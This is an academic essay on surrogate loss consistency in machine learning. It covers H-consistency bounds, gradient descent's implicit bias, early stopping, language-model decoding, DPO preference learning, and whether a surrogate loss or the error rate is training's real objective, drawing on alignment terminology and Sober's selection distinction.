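In the same paper, Mao and colleagues compared five members of the family on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. They trained a ResNet-34 for 200 epochs with each loss, chose the best of three learning rates, and averaged the accuracy over three runs. The table also gives the cap on error from the formulas above when the surrogate shortfall and gap total 0.02.

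| Loss | Cap, 10 classes | Cap, 100 classes | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-exponential (τ = 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 87.37% | 57.87% |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 90.28% | 65.52% |
| Cross-entropy (τ = 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 92.59% | 70.93% |
| Generalised cross-entropy (τ = 1.5) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 92.03% | 69.87% |
| Mean absolute error (τ = 2) | 0.20 | None | 90.35% | 8.99% |

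Cross-entropy did best on both datasets. Mao and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. When each input has only one possible label, they prove that an upper limit on the gap falls as τ rises, which favours larger values of τ. Above τ = 1, the factor that grows with the number of classes favours smaller values. They add that the mean absolute error is hard to optimise with deep networks, which probably explains its 8.99% accuracy on CIFAR-100 better than the bound does.

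The evidence for the gap explanation is weak. Suppose labels are certain, scores are unlimited, and the best network in the class has a sum-exponential risk of r. The gap is then r for the sum-exponential loss and at most ln(1 + r) for cross-entropy. If r = 0.02, these values are 0.0200 and 0.0198. If r = 0.5, the bounds under perfect minimisation limit the error to about 87% for the sum-exponential loss and 83% for cross-entropy. These limits never differ by more than four percentage points, but the accuracies on CIFAR-100 differ by 13. The explanation also fits poorly with the suggestion that gaps are close to zero for complex networks, because the gaps would then hardly differ between losses. Differences in optimisation and in performance on new data could produce the same ranking.

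The paper also uses its theory to design a loss for adversarial training, and compares it with TRADES, a leading method at the time. On CIFAR-10, the new loss improved accuracy under a strong standard attack by at least 0.6 percentage points for all three networks tested. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 1.12 points on attacked images and 2.54 on unaltered ones. In 2026, Mohri and Zhong reported that their linear-core loss beat cross-entropy by 2.6% on CIFAR-10 with image-dependent label noise. They attribute this gain to the loss's constant gradient near the decision boundary, a property of training that the bound doesn't describe.

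### Later refinements

Early proofs handled each loss separately. Later work reduced many of them to one calculation, which finds the smallest surrogate regret that a mistake of a given size can have. It also covered hypothesis classes with bounded scores as well as complete ones.

In *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) let the inequality at each input include factors that depend on the input and on the function under study. The resulting bound has an extra multiplier that can be smaller for some functions than for others. Gao and Zhou had shown that AdaBoost and RankBoost have the same optimal scores when the class is unrestricted. When applied to these two methods, the new bound shows that the shortfall in RankBoost's loss is at most the shortfall in AdaBoost's times a factor that depends on the classifier's error, but no such bound exists for the hinge loss.

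The enhanced bounds also improve when few inputs are nearly ambiguous. *Beyond Tsybakov* (Mohri and Zhong, 2025) weakens this requirement with a condition that depends on where a given function disagrees with the Bayes classifier, so ambiguous inputs do less harm where the two agree. The rates still range from square-root to linear, depending on the noise.

Researchers have extended H-consistency bounds to abstention, structured prediction and, in *Mind the Gap* (2026), learning from preferences. But according to the 2024 growth-rate paper, general pairwise ranking with linear models or neural networks has no meaningful such bounds, even though some of the surrogates are Bayes consistent.

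None of these refinements removes the gaps. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* describes the remainder Γ(Mφ) − M as a constant that depends on the class and the distribution and that training cannot reduce. Using a different surrogate can also change it.

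## Do the guarantees reach the losses that train neural networks and language models?

The guarantees so far concern a function's surrogate risk over a whole population. Engineers train a network by running gradient descent on a finite sample and stopping after some number of steps. With a language model, they also choose a procedure that turns its probabilities into text. The training and this procedure both affect whether a low surrogate loss leads to a low target loss.

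### Training losses that have no minimum

*Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that if a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up its weights brings the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights make it zero. This holds for every linear classifier that separates the data, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training will produce.

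Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent is run on separable data, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

Suppose there are two training examples, at (2, 0) and (0, 1), both with the label +1, and the classifier has two weights and no intercept. Any two positive weights get both examples right. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), which gives them equal margins. Starting from zero with steps of size 1, gradient descent gives:

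| Steps | Weights | w₁/w₂ | Training loss | Predicted label at (1, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (3.8, 6.2) | 0.61 | 0.0013 | +1 |
| 1,000,000 | (7.3, 13.1) | 0.55 | 0.0000013 | −1 |
| Limit | infinite | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |

Between the two rows, the loss fell by a factor of 1,000 and the training error stayed at zero, but the prediction for a new input changed. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain why continuing to train after the training error reaches zero can be useful, even while the loss on held-out data rises.

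The limit also depends on the surrogate's tail, meaning how the loss falls as the margin grows. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found the same limit for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the margin, including the logistic loss. This result doesn't hold for heavier tails. In the example, a loss that falls like 1/m would send w₁/w₂ to about 0.79, and the new input would keep the label +1 however long training lasted. Such a loss can be convex and Bayes consistent, so two consistent surrogates can both approach zero on the same training data and yield different classifiers.

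### Stopping early when labels are noisy

A model with more parameters than training examples can often fit every training label, including the ones that are wrong by chance. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, assume that inputs are normally distributed and that labels follow a logistic model. Under these assumptions, a linear function gives the true log-odds and minimises both the logistic risk and the error rate. The restriction to linear functions therefore does no harm, so any failure must come from the sample or the training.

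If gradient descent runs forever in this setting, the logistic risk on the population goes to infinity. The weights keep growing in a nearly fixed direction, so every score grows in proportion. Because labels are noisy, some share of new examples always falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and the loss on those examples grows with the score. This doesn't contradict Bayes consistency, which applies when the surrogate risk on the population approaches its minimum, because here only the average training loss does.

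With a well-chosen stopping time, the excess logistic risk and the excess error both approach zero as the sample grows. Early stopping can also require far less data than fitting all the training labels. Wu and colleagues describe a family of problems in which the number of dimensions is proportional to n·ln n, for n examples. Every classifier that fits all the training labels then has an excess error of at least a constant divided by √(ln n). Halving that lower bound requires quadrupling ln n, which means going from 1,000 examples to 10¹², for instance. Early stopping can reach a small excess error with a number of examples that grows only polynomially in the inverse of that error.

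The theorem's stopping rule depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem proves that a good stopping time exists but doesn't show how to find it. If the labels don't follow a logistic model, a similar argument still bounds the logistic risk relative to the best linear function, but it no longer bounds the error rate. Wu and colleagues also show that early stopping acts much like a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. When the two methods are matched in strength, the weight vectors they produce are at most 45 degrees apart.

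These results are compatible with Soudry and colleagues' argument for longer training. The maximum-margin classifier generalises well when labels have little noise and the classes are far apart, and Wu and colleagues cite some noisy high-dimensional problems where it also generalises well.

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in which gradient descent trains only the weights on the inputs. The result holds for any distribution with bounded inputs. As the data, the width and the training time increase together, the network's logistic risk approaches the lowest that any measurable function can reach, so its error rate approaches the Bayes risk. Increasing the width gradually removes the restriction on the model class, so Bartlett and colleagues' theorem applies in full.

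The proof requires networks far too wide to be practical. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an excess logistic risk of 0.1 on noisy data requires about 10⁸ hidden units if one knows how far the weights should move, and about 2 × 10¹³ otherwise. Easier data require far fewer. The proof also covers only the early phase of training, when the weights are still close to their random starting values and the network hasn't begun to learn features.

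Ji and colleagues prove that something like early stopping is necessary when inputs have a single feature, but they don't prove that early stopping is necessary for networks. Consider a rule that fits every training label and doesn't change its prediction between neighbouring examples with the same label. Suppose the label is +1 with probability η = 0.8 at every input. In about 4% of neighbouring pairs, both examples then have the label −1, and between them the rule predicts −1, which raises the chance of an error from 0.2 to 0.8. Its excess error is therefore at least about 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, however large the sample. With more features the result may differ, because some rules that fit every training label improve as the dimension grows.

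### From next-token probabilities to text

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), based on the tokens before it. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is Bayes consistent for picking the most likely next token. But people usually want a whole answer, so a decoding rule has to choose one token after another. The decoding rule turns probabilities into an answer, as taking the sign turns a score into a class in binary classification.

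Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, asked which decoding rules are consistent if the next-token probabilities converge to the true ones. Under this assumption, training minimises the surrogate completely, so any remaining failure is due to decoding.

Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely sequence. For example, suppose every answer has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, the second token is C, D or E with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After B, it is always C. The sequence AC then has probability 0.30, AD has 0.18, AE has 0.12 and BC has 0.40. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with AC, even though BC is more likely.

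| Decoding rule | Output | Chance that the whole sequence is right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | AC | 30% | 0.70 |
| Most likely sequence | BC | 40% | 0.90 |
| Random sampling | any of the four | 30% | 0.94 |

Greedy decoding is the best of the three rules if the target is the number of wrong tokens, and picking the most likely sequence is best if the whole answer must be right. Sampling is worst or tied for worst on both measures, but only it reproduces the true distribution, with BC making up 40% of its answers, AC 30%, and so on.

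Trauger and Tewari proved that sampling is consistent for imitation on every distribution. They measure imitation by the cross-entropy of the decoder's output, which is infinite for a deterministic rule whenever several answers are possible, because the rule gives some of them zero probability. For whole-sequence accuracy, an optimal rule must always produce a most likely sequence, so it can choose at random only among ties. Except in special cases, such as when only one answer is possible, no decoding rule is optimal for both targets.

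Deployed systems often use a compromise called temperature scaling, which raises each next-token probability to a power, rescales the results to sum to 1, then samples. Squaring and rescaling 0.6 and 0.4 gives about 0.69 and 0.31. For any power other than 1, this is optimal for imitation only if the true distribution is uniform or allows a single answer. It is also suboptimal for accuracy, because it sometimes picks a less likely sequence. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers mostly tune such settings by hand after training, and proposes a model that predicts its own temperature at each token.

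### The cost of finding the best sequence

The most likely sequence can be very hard to find. Trauger and Tewari proved that if a decoder can only query next-token probabilities, no polynomial-time rule is optimal for whole-sequence accuracy on every distribution. If every token the decoder has checked so far is equally likely, an unchecked branch might still have all its probability on one continuation, which would make that sequence the most likely. To rule this out, the decoder has to check almost every branch, which means about 10⁹⁴ probabilities for 20-token answers with a 50,000-token vocabulary.

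This is a worst case. Adding a token to a sequence never raises its probability, so a decoder that has found an answer with probability 0.4 can discard every partial answer less likely than that. Search is hardest when all answers are about equally unlikely, as they may be for long texts.

Looking only a few tokens ahead takes less computation, but a longer lookahead isn't always better. Take four sequences of three tokens, where 000 has probability 0.41, 011 has 0.10, 110 has 0.24 and 111 has 0.25. Greedy decoding starts with 0, which has probability 0.51, and then finds the best sequence, 000. A rule that looks two tokens ahead compares 00 at 0.41 with 11 at 0.49, starts with 1, and ends with 111. Trauger and Tewari proved that for any two lookahead lengths shorter than the whole sequence, there is a distribution on which the shorter lookahead is optimal and the longer one isn't.

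They also ran simulations on random Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the previous one. Each setting used 200 chains, with up to eight possible tokens and sequences of up to eight tokens. The decoder had the true probabilities, looked ahead by a fixed number of tokens, and kept one token at a time. When the target was the number of wrong tokens, the decoder missed the best sequence about 10% of the time even in favourable cases, with short sequences and most of the probability on a few of them. It generally did better when the whole sequence had to be right. The simulations measured how often the output was optimal, not how much accuracy a suboptimal output lost, and random chains are only a rough stand-in for language.

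### Learning from preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, which scores answers, by applying the logistic loss to the score of the preferred answer minus that of the other. A second stage then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and defines the score of an answer y as

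s(y) = β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y to the prompt, π_ref(y) is the same probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a positive constant. DPO applies the same logistic loss to the difference between the two answers' scores. With β = 1, doubling the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's gives a difference of ln 2, which corresponds to a predicted two-thirds chance that people prefer that answer.

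*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the accuracy of these predictions as the target. If a function can give any score difference to any pair of answers, learning preferences is ordinary binary classification with the pair as the input, so the logistic loss is calibrated for it and the usual square-root bound applies. The paper presents this as a standard result in a new setting.

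Accuracy in this sense compares the trained model with the reference model, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will give the preferred answer more often than the other. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.20, and training changes these to 0.02 and 0.10. The pair counts as correct under DPO because the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the other, but the other is still five times as likely.

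Both probabilities can also fall while their ratio improves. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models on preference data and found that a training step sometimes lowered the score of the preferred answer or raised the score of the rejected one. They also proved a weaker guarantee for DPO and related methods, which holds under mild conditions. If the model is at a strict local minimum of the loss, adding a comparison with a very small weight doesn't reduce the score difference between the two answers being compared.

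### A calibrated loss with a vacuous bound

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that, for certain classes of scoring functions, no standard surrogate has a useful H-consistency bound for ranking pairs. Any function Γ that is continuous at zero and makes the bound hold for every distribution must be at least 1 everywhere, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

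The main assumption is that, for any ε > 0, there is a pair of answers whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in the class. Mohri and Zhong call such a class equicontinuous, though they note that their definition is non-standard. The class must also contain the zero function and be able to rank any given pair either way. The proof then has three steps:

1. Choose a pair whose scores differ by less than 0.01 under every function, and suppose that people always prefer the second answer. Some function in the class ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest error rate is zero.
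2. Consider the function that scores everything zero. Under the paper's convention for ties it picks the first answer, so its error rate is 100%. Its logistic loss, with β = 1, is ln 2, or 0.693.
3. No function in the class has a logistic loss below ln(1 + e^(−0.01)), or 0.688. The zero function is therefore within 0.005 of the minimum while getting every comparison wrong. Replacing 0.01 with smaller and smaller numbers makes this surrogate shortfall as small as one likes.

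The argument concerns functions near the minimum and uses a different pair for each degree of nearness. On any one pair, a function that ranks the answers wrongly has a loss of at least 0.693, and functions that rank them correctly have a lower loss. The exact minimiser, if there is one, therefore ranks the pair correctly, and so does any function close enough to the minimum. But no single formula specifies how close is close enough for every pair. The proof doesn't show that minimising the loss on a fixed distribution leads to the wrong ranking, although a restricted function class can cause that in other ways.

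This theorem is compatible with Wills and colleagues' because theirs allows unrestricted functions, which can give any pair a large score difference. The same change occurred with bounded linear functions, whose H-consistency bound became useless as the largest allowed intercept approached zero.

The abstract of *Mind the Gap* claims more than the paper proves when it states that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. The error can be arbitrarily high when the surrogate loss approaches the lowest value achievable in the class, but not when it approaches zero. As in ordinary classification, an average logistic loss of 0.07 allows an error rate of at most about 10%.

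The assumption also probably doesn't fit language models. If a class contains every multiple of its scoring functions, any nonzero difference between a pair's scores can grow without limit, so no pair's scores stay within ε of each other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover models with unbounded scores, yet Mohri and Zhong assume such models in a later, positive result. They prove that driving the DPO loss to zero also removes all ranking errors when there are finitely many pairs, people's preferences are certain, and the model can rank every pair correctly.

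### The cost of giving each answer one score

DPO gives each answer only one score, so, as in the earlier ranking example, even an unlimited network can't produce every set of preferences. Write f(1, 2) for the score of answer 1 minus the score of answer 2, and so on. Around any three answers the differences cancel:

f(1, 2) + f(2, 3) + f(3, 1) = 0

For the logistic loss, the optimal value of f is the log-odds of the preference. Real log-odds need not sum to zero around a triangle of three answers. Wills and colleagues call this sum the triangle's curl. The triangle-curl is the average squared curl over random triples of answers. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another is σ of the difference between their scores.

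Suppose people compare each pair of three answers equally often. Answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability 0.51, answer 2 beats answer 3 with probability 0.99, and answer 1 beats answer 3 with probability 0.51. The order 1, 2, 3 agrees with every majority. The log-odds are 0.04, 4.60 and 0.04, so the curl is 0.04 + 4.60 − 0.04 = 4.60.

At the minimum of the logistic loss, the predicted number of wins for each answer matches the actual number. Per comparison with each rival, answer 1 has 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 expected wins, answer 2 has 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48, and answer 3 has 0.50. Solving for the scores gives about 0.03, 0.72 and −0.75:

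| Comparison | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 2 beats 3 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 1 beats 3 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

If β = 1 and the reference model assigns the three answers equal probability, DPO's optimum gives answer 2 about 58% of the time and answer 1 about 29%, although a majority prefers answer 1 to answer 2. More data or a larger network wouldn't change this.

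The order 2, 1, 3 is only slightly less accurate here than 1, 2, 3, predicting 66.3% of comparisons correctly instead of 67.0%. It also isn't obviously a mistake, since answer 2 beats a randomly chosen rival 74% of the time and answer 1 only 51%. Ranking by average wins is a voting method called the Borda count, and *Mind the Gap* credits Gölz and colleagues with showing that DPO effectively acts as a Borda count. When all pairs are compared equally often, the logistic loss picks the right order by Borda count but the wrong one for pairwise accuracy.

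The order also depends on which comparisons people make. Answer 1 would move ahead of answer 2 if people compared those two more than 24 times as often as either of the other pairs. Answer 1 would also move ahead if nobody compared answers 1 and 3, because scores could then fit the other two probabilities exactly.

Wills and colleagues proved that the lowest excess logistic risk of a score-based model is at most the triangle-curl divided by 24, plus a term that shrinks as the network grows. Their theorem assumes that the two answers in a comparison are drawn independently, so in this example an answer would be compared with itself a third of the time. The triangle-curl is then 4.69, which gives an upper bound of 0.196. The actual excess is about 0.066. They also proved a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, which holds when both the true and the fitted probabilities stay away from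 0 and 1, so a larger network can't remove this part of the risk.

The fitted scores can give the right order even when the triangle-curl is positive. If answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 3, each with probability 0.6, the curl is 0.41, but the fitted scores still give the order 1, 2, 3. The lower bound applies to the logistic risk and doesn't imply a loss of accuracy.

### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong's remedy for the vacuous bound is to shift the loss. In place of φ(m), where m is the score of the preferred answer minus that of the other, they use φ(m − γ) for some γ > 0. A pair then has a low loss only if the preferred answer leads by more than γ. Any wrongly ranked pair has a shifted loss of at least φ(−γ), which leads to the bound

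R(f) − R*(H) + M ≤ (shifted surrogate shortfall + its minimizability gap)/φ(−γ) + A

The new term A is the average of the lowest shifted loss the class can reach on each pair, divided by φ(−γ), minus the average of the lowest error rate it can reach on each pair.

Because A can be very large, the bound doesn't establish Mohri and Zhong's claim that the margin is necessary for consistency. In their counterexample, where no function separates the two answers by more than 0.01, γ = 1 gives an A of at least 0.994 for the logistic loss. The new bound therefore allows almost any error rate in the case that motivated it.

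With noisy preferences, A can be large even for unrestricted functions. If people prefer one answer 70% of the time, A is about 0.54 for the same loss and margin. The bound then allows a perfect minimiser of the shifted loss to have an excess error of up to 54 percentage points, whereas the ordinary calibration argument shows that the excess error is zero. A vanishes when preferences are certain and the model can rank every pair correctly with unlimited scores, but the unshifted loss also works in that case.

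Mohri and Zhong also argue that when scores are bounded, losses that grow faster for wrong predictions have better guarantees, so they rank the cubic hinge above the logistic loss. Ben-David and colleagues' results for linear classifiers suggest nearly the opposite, but under different assumptions. Mohri and Zhong consider models that can rank every pair correctly but not by a wide enough margin, whereas some errors are unavoidable in Ben-David and colleagues' examples.

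A fixed margin also requires the model to clearly prefer one of two answers even when they mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong's method, SA-DPO, therefore makes the margin proportional to the distance between the answers, measured for example by how much their numerical representations differ. They compared it with DPO and with SimPO, an earlier method that uses a fixed margin and no reference model. The table shows the share of test pairs each method ranked correctly, averaged over five runs. "Ambiguous" pairs are those whose answers are closer in meaning than those in the median pair.

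| Model and data | Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | Distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | Ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | Most ambiguous 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO-Mix-7k | Distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO-Mix-7k | Ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

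SA-DPO did best in every row, with gains over DPO of about two percentage points on most pairs and 11 on the most ambiguous ones. An automatic judge comparing full answers from the Qwen models preferred SA-DPO's to DPO's 58.5% of the time. These improvements are useful, but they are weak evidence for the consistency argument because changing the margin also changes the gradients and how strongly the model fits each pair. Either effect could raise accuracy whether or not the bound is informative.

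## Does consistency justify calling the target the real objective?

The argument from consistency assumes that training reduces the surrogate and that minimising the surrogate also minimises the target. Both assumptions are true for logistic regression with unlimited data and unrestricted functions. Whether the target is therefore the real objective of training depends on what "objective" means. It could mean what people intend, what has the same optima as the surrogate, what ranks all models the same way as the surrogate, or what determines the course of training, and the answer differs between these definitions.

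### What people want from training

*Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, treats the training cost as a way to improve some other measure of performance. A more recent textbook chapter, *Generalization in Deep Learning*, calls optimisation "merely a means to an end", the end being good performance on new examples.

These are claims about people's purposes, and one way to test them is to ask what people would be willing to replace. Suppose a developer would replace the logistic loss with the hinge loss if that lowered the error rate, but would not replace the error rate with another measure just because that measure was easier to reduce. Lowering the error rate is then the developer's aim, and the loss is a means to it.

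*Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions* (Hennig and Kutlukaya, 2007) describes a case of this kind of swap. A restaurant chain wanted to predict the turnover of new branches from variables such as local population and the number of competitors. Hennig and Kutlukaya invented the restaurant story because the original study was confidential, but the rankings below are real. They fitted linear formulas to data on 154 branches using five methods, each with its own fitting criterion. They compared the methods by predicting each branch's turnover from a formula fitted to the other 153 and scoring the predictions with a separately chosen loss.

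They designed that loss around the company's needs. Managers can react to a very wrong forecast by changing staff or closing a branch, so beyond some point it hardly matters how wrong the forecast was. The loss was therefore the squared relative error up to a limit, and constant above it. The company first set the limit at 10%, then raised it to 20% because fewer than a third of each method's predictions were within 10%.

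| Fitting method | Rank by squared error | Rank by absolute error | Rank with 10% limit | Rank with 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Huber M-estimator | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Bisquare M-estimator | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| MM-estimator | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Least median of squares | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Least squares came last under the company's final loss. It wasn't even the best method by squared error, probably because a few unusual branches distorted the fit. The fitting criteria were interchangeable, and the company's loss was used to choose between them, so that loss was the objective in the sense of intention. This conclusion doesn't depend on a consistency theorem, since nobody had to show that any of the five methods was consistent for that loss.

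Hennig and Kutlukaya describe the choice of a loss as translating an informal aim into mathematics. They argue that no formal procedure can make this choice, because the procedure would need another loss to define a good choice. They also reject the idea that the negative log-likelihood, such as the logistic loss, is the "true" loss for a statistical model. They think this idea confuses a criterion for fitting a model with a standard for judging its predictions.

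In one simulation study, the aim is to predict values from an exponential distribution with the smallest expected absolute error, given a sample of 20. The best prediction is the distribution's median. One way to estimate it is to use the sample median, which minimises the absolute error on the sample. Another is to fit the distribution by maximum likelihood and calculate the median of the fitted distribution. The likelihood method did better in 6,098 of 10,000 runs, so optimising a different function served the aim better than optimising the target directly. The likelihood method can do badly, however, if the data don't come from an exponential distribution.

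Logistic regression can also serve different aims. An insurer may need the probability that a customer will make a claim, while the developer of a spam filter needs only a label for each message. The logistic loss may be the insurer's actual target, but for the developer it is a surrogate. It is consistent for the error rate in both cases, so consistency isn't sufficient to show that someone is aiming at accuracy. It isn't necessary either, since Crammer and Singer wanted accurate classifiers even though their loss is consistent for abstention rather than for the error rate.

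The target may itself stand in for something else. Hennig and Kutlukaya note that the restaurant data recorded turnover, although the company's gains and losses depended on profit. *Choice of Metrics*, a post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, argues that the best measure of success is the loss you actually incur in the world. It adds that this loss is sometimes unknown, or the prediction feeds into a process so complicated that its effect is unclear. If standing in for something else disqualifies a surrogate from being the real objective, it would often disqualify the error rate too.

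### What consistency establishes about optima

Bartlett and colleagues describe consistency results as reassurance that using a surrogate won't, in the end, prevent reaching the Bayes risk. This is a weaker claim than saying the surrogate and target are the same objective.

If the learner can choose any function, consistency implies that every minimiser of the surrogate also minimises the target, but the target can have other minimisers too. For example, with a single input whose label is +1 with probability 0.7, every positive score minimises the error rate, but the only optimal score is 0.40 for the squared loss, 0.42 for the exponential loss, 0.85 for the logistic loss and 1 for the hinge loss. A score of 5 is just as accurate as any of these, but its expected exponential loss is about 44.5, compared with a minimum of 0.917.

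Consistency is a one-way relation, which is too weak to identify the objective of training. Take a spam filter's error rate on messages that arrive on a Tuesday. With unrestricted functions, driving the logistic risk to its minimum also drives this error rate to its minimum, so the logistic loss is consistent for it. The logistic loss is even consistent for a target that equals zero whatever the filter predicts, because every function minimises that target. If consistency were enough to make a target the objective of training, both of these targets would be objectives.

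A defender of the inference could apply a stricter standard that requires the surrogate and the target to have exactly the same minimisers. This rules out the Tuesday errors, but it also rules out the error rate, as the single-input example shows. For the logistic loss, one target that meets the standard is the squared error of the predicted probability. The objective of logistic regression would then be accurate probabilities, and accurate labels would be a by-product.

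Even the one-way relation requires ideal conditions. With linear classifiers, minimising a consistent surrogate can produce a classifier that is wrong 90% of the time, even though another linear classifier is wrong only 10% of the time. In such a case, the second premise of the argument is false.

Researchers who study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, use a definition with a similar form. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines an objective function as "outer aligned" if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. Roughly, an intent-aligned model behaves as if it had a goal whose perfect pursuit people would find acceptable. Like Bayes consistency, this definition requires every optimum by one standard to be satisfactory by another, and it doesn't cover imperfect training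 on limited data. Even when the condition holds, the definition still distinguishes the training objective from what people want.

If sharing an objective means ranking all models in the same order, consistency does not imply that a surrogate shares its target's objective. Apart from how a zero margin is treated, only a rescaled or shifted 0-1 loss ranks every classifier as the error rate does.

### What determines the course of training

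Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss at each example's margin. A negative slope pushes the parameters toward a larger margin for that example, a positive slope pushes them toward a smaller one, and a steeper slope pushes harder.

| Loss | Slope at a margin of −3 | Slope at a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | −1 | 0 |
| Logistic | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| Exponential | −20.1 | −0.05 |
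| Squared | −8 | 4 |

Replacing any of these surrogates with the 0-1 loss would stop gradient descent at its starting point. Switching from one consistent surrogate to another also changes the updates. For example, at a margin of −3, the exponential loss has about 20 times the slope of the hinge loss, and at a margin of 3, the squared loss pushes a correct prediction back towards the boundary.

By contrast, once people have chosen a surrogate, changing only the target does not change the updates. Suppose a clinic wants accurate diagnoses and trains a model to minimise the logistic loss. It then decides that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it retrains the model with the same data, settings and random numbers, the updates and final weights will be the same. The clinic changes only the cut-off it uses for a positive diagnosis.

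The target can still influence which model people keep. *Optimization for Training Deep Models* explains that developers often stop training early, typically when the true loss, such as the 0-1 loss, stops improving on a validation set. At that point the surrogate may still have large gradients. Changing the target could then change when training stops, and so change the final weights.

This influence is limited. Suppose a developer saves 50 versions of a model during training and keeps the one with the fewest validation errors. Choosing one of 50 versions conveys at most about 5.6 bits of information about the error rate. The surrogate's gradients, the data and the starting point determined all 50 versions. The developer could select a version the same way after training with an inconsistent surrogate, so the target's influence here doesn't come from consistency.

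*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the algorithm that searches for a model the base optimizer, and defines its base objective as whatever criterion it uses to select between possible systems. For gradient descent on the logistic loss, that criterion is the logistic loss. The paper treats the programmers' intended goal as separate from the base objective and calls the task of closing the gap between them the outer alignment problem, which would not exist if the intended goal were automatically the base objective.

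They also write that people optimise image classifiers to achieve low error, which sounds closer to calling the error rate the objective. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one is about gradient descent and this one is about the whole process of building a classifier. On a natural extension of their definition, training with early stopping has two base objectives, the surrogate for the gradient steps and the validation error for choosing when to stop.

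Neither the surrogate nor the target has to be an objective of the trained model itself. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which people designed to keep water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. They say image classifiers generally don't perform optimisation either.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "loss", which can mean either what someone wants to avoid or part of a training method. In *Loss*, Campolo (2025) traces the statistical term to Wald's work in 1939, where it could mean the money an error costs. In machine learning, the training program also uses the loss to update the weights.

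### Selection of accuracy and selection for accuracy

Philosophers of biology have studied a similar question about natural selection. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) restates his 1984 distinction between selection *for* a trait and selection *of* a trait. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the cause.

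One example is a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red, and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles pass through, so there is selection of red marbles, but the selection is for roundness, because a round green marble would also have passed through.

Sober adds that "selection for" is an opaque context, meaning that a true statement can become false when we replace one description with another that applies to exactly the same things. In this batch, "round" and "red" apply to the same marbles, but the toy selects only for roundness. "Objective" seems to work the same way. If it does, we couldn't infer "training aims at a low error rate" from "training aims at a low surrogate loss" just because the surrogate and the target had exactly the same minimisers on every distribution.

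Sober doesn't discuss machine learning, but we can apply his distinction by varying accuracy while holding the surrogate loss fixed. Suppose one classifier has a margin of 0.1 on each of ten examples, and another has a margin of 5 on nine of them and −6.38 on the tenth. Their error rates are 0% and 10%, but both have a mean logistic loss of 0.644. A procedure that keeps the classifier with the lower logistic loss has no basis for choosing between them. If the tenth margin rises to −6, the procedure keeps the less accurate classifier, although neither error rate has changed. The procedure therefore selects for low logistic loss, and any selection of accurate classifiers results from the correlation between low loss and accuracy.

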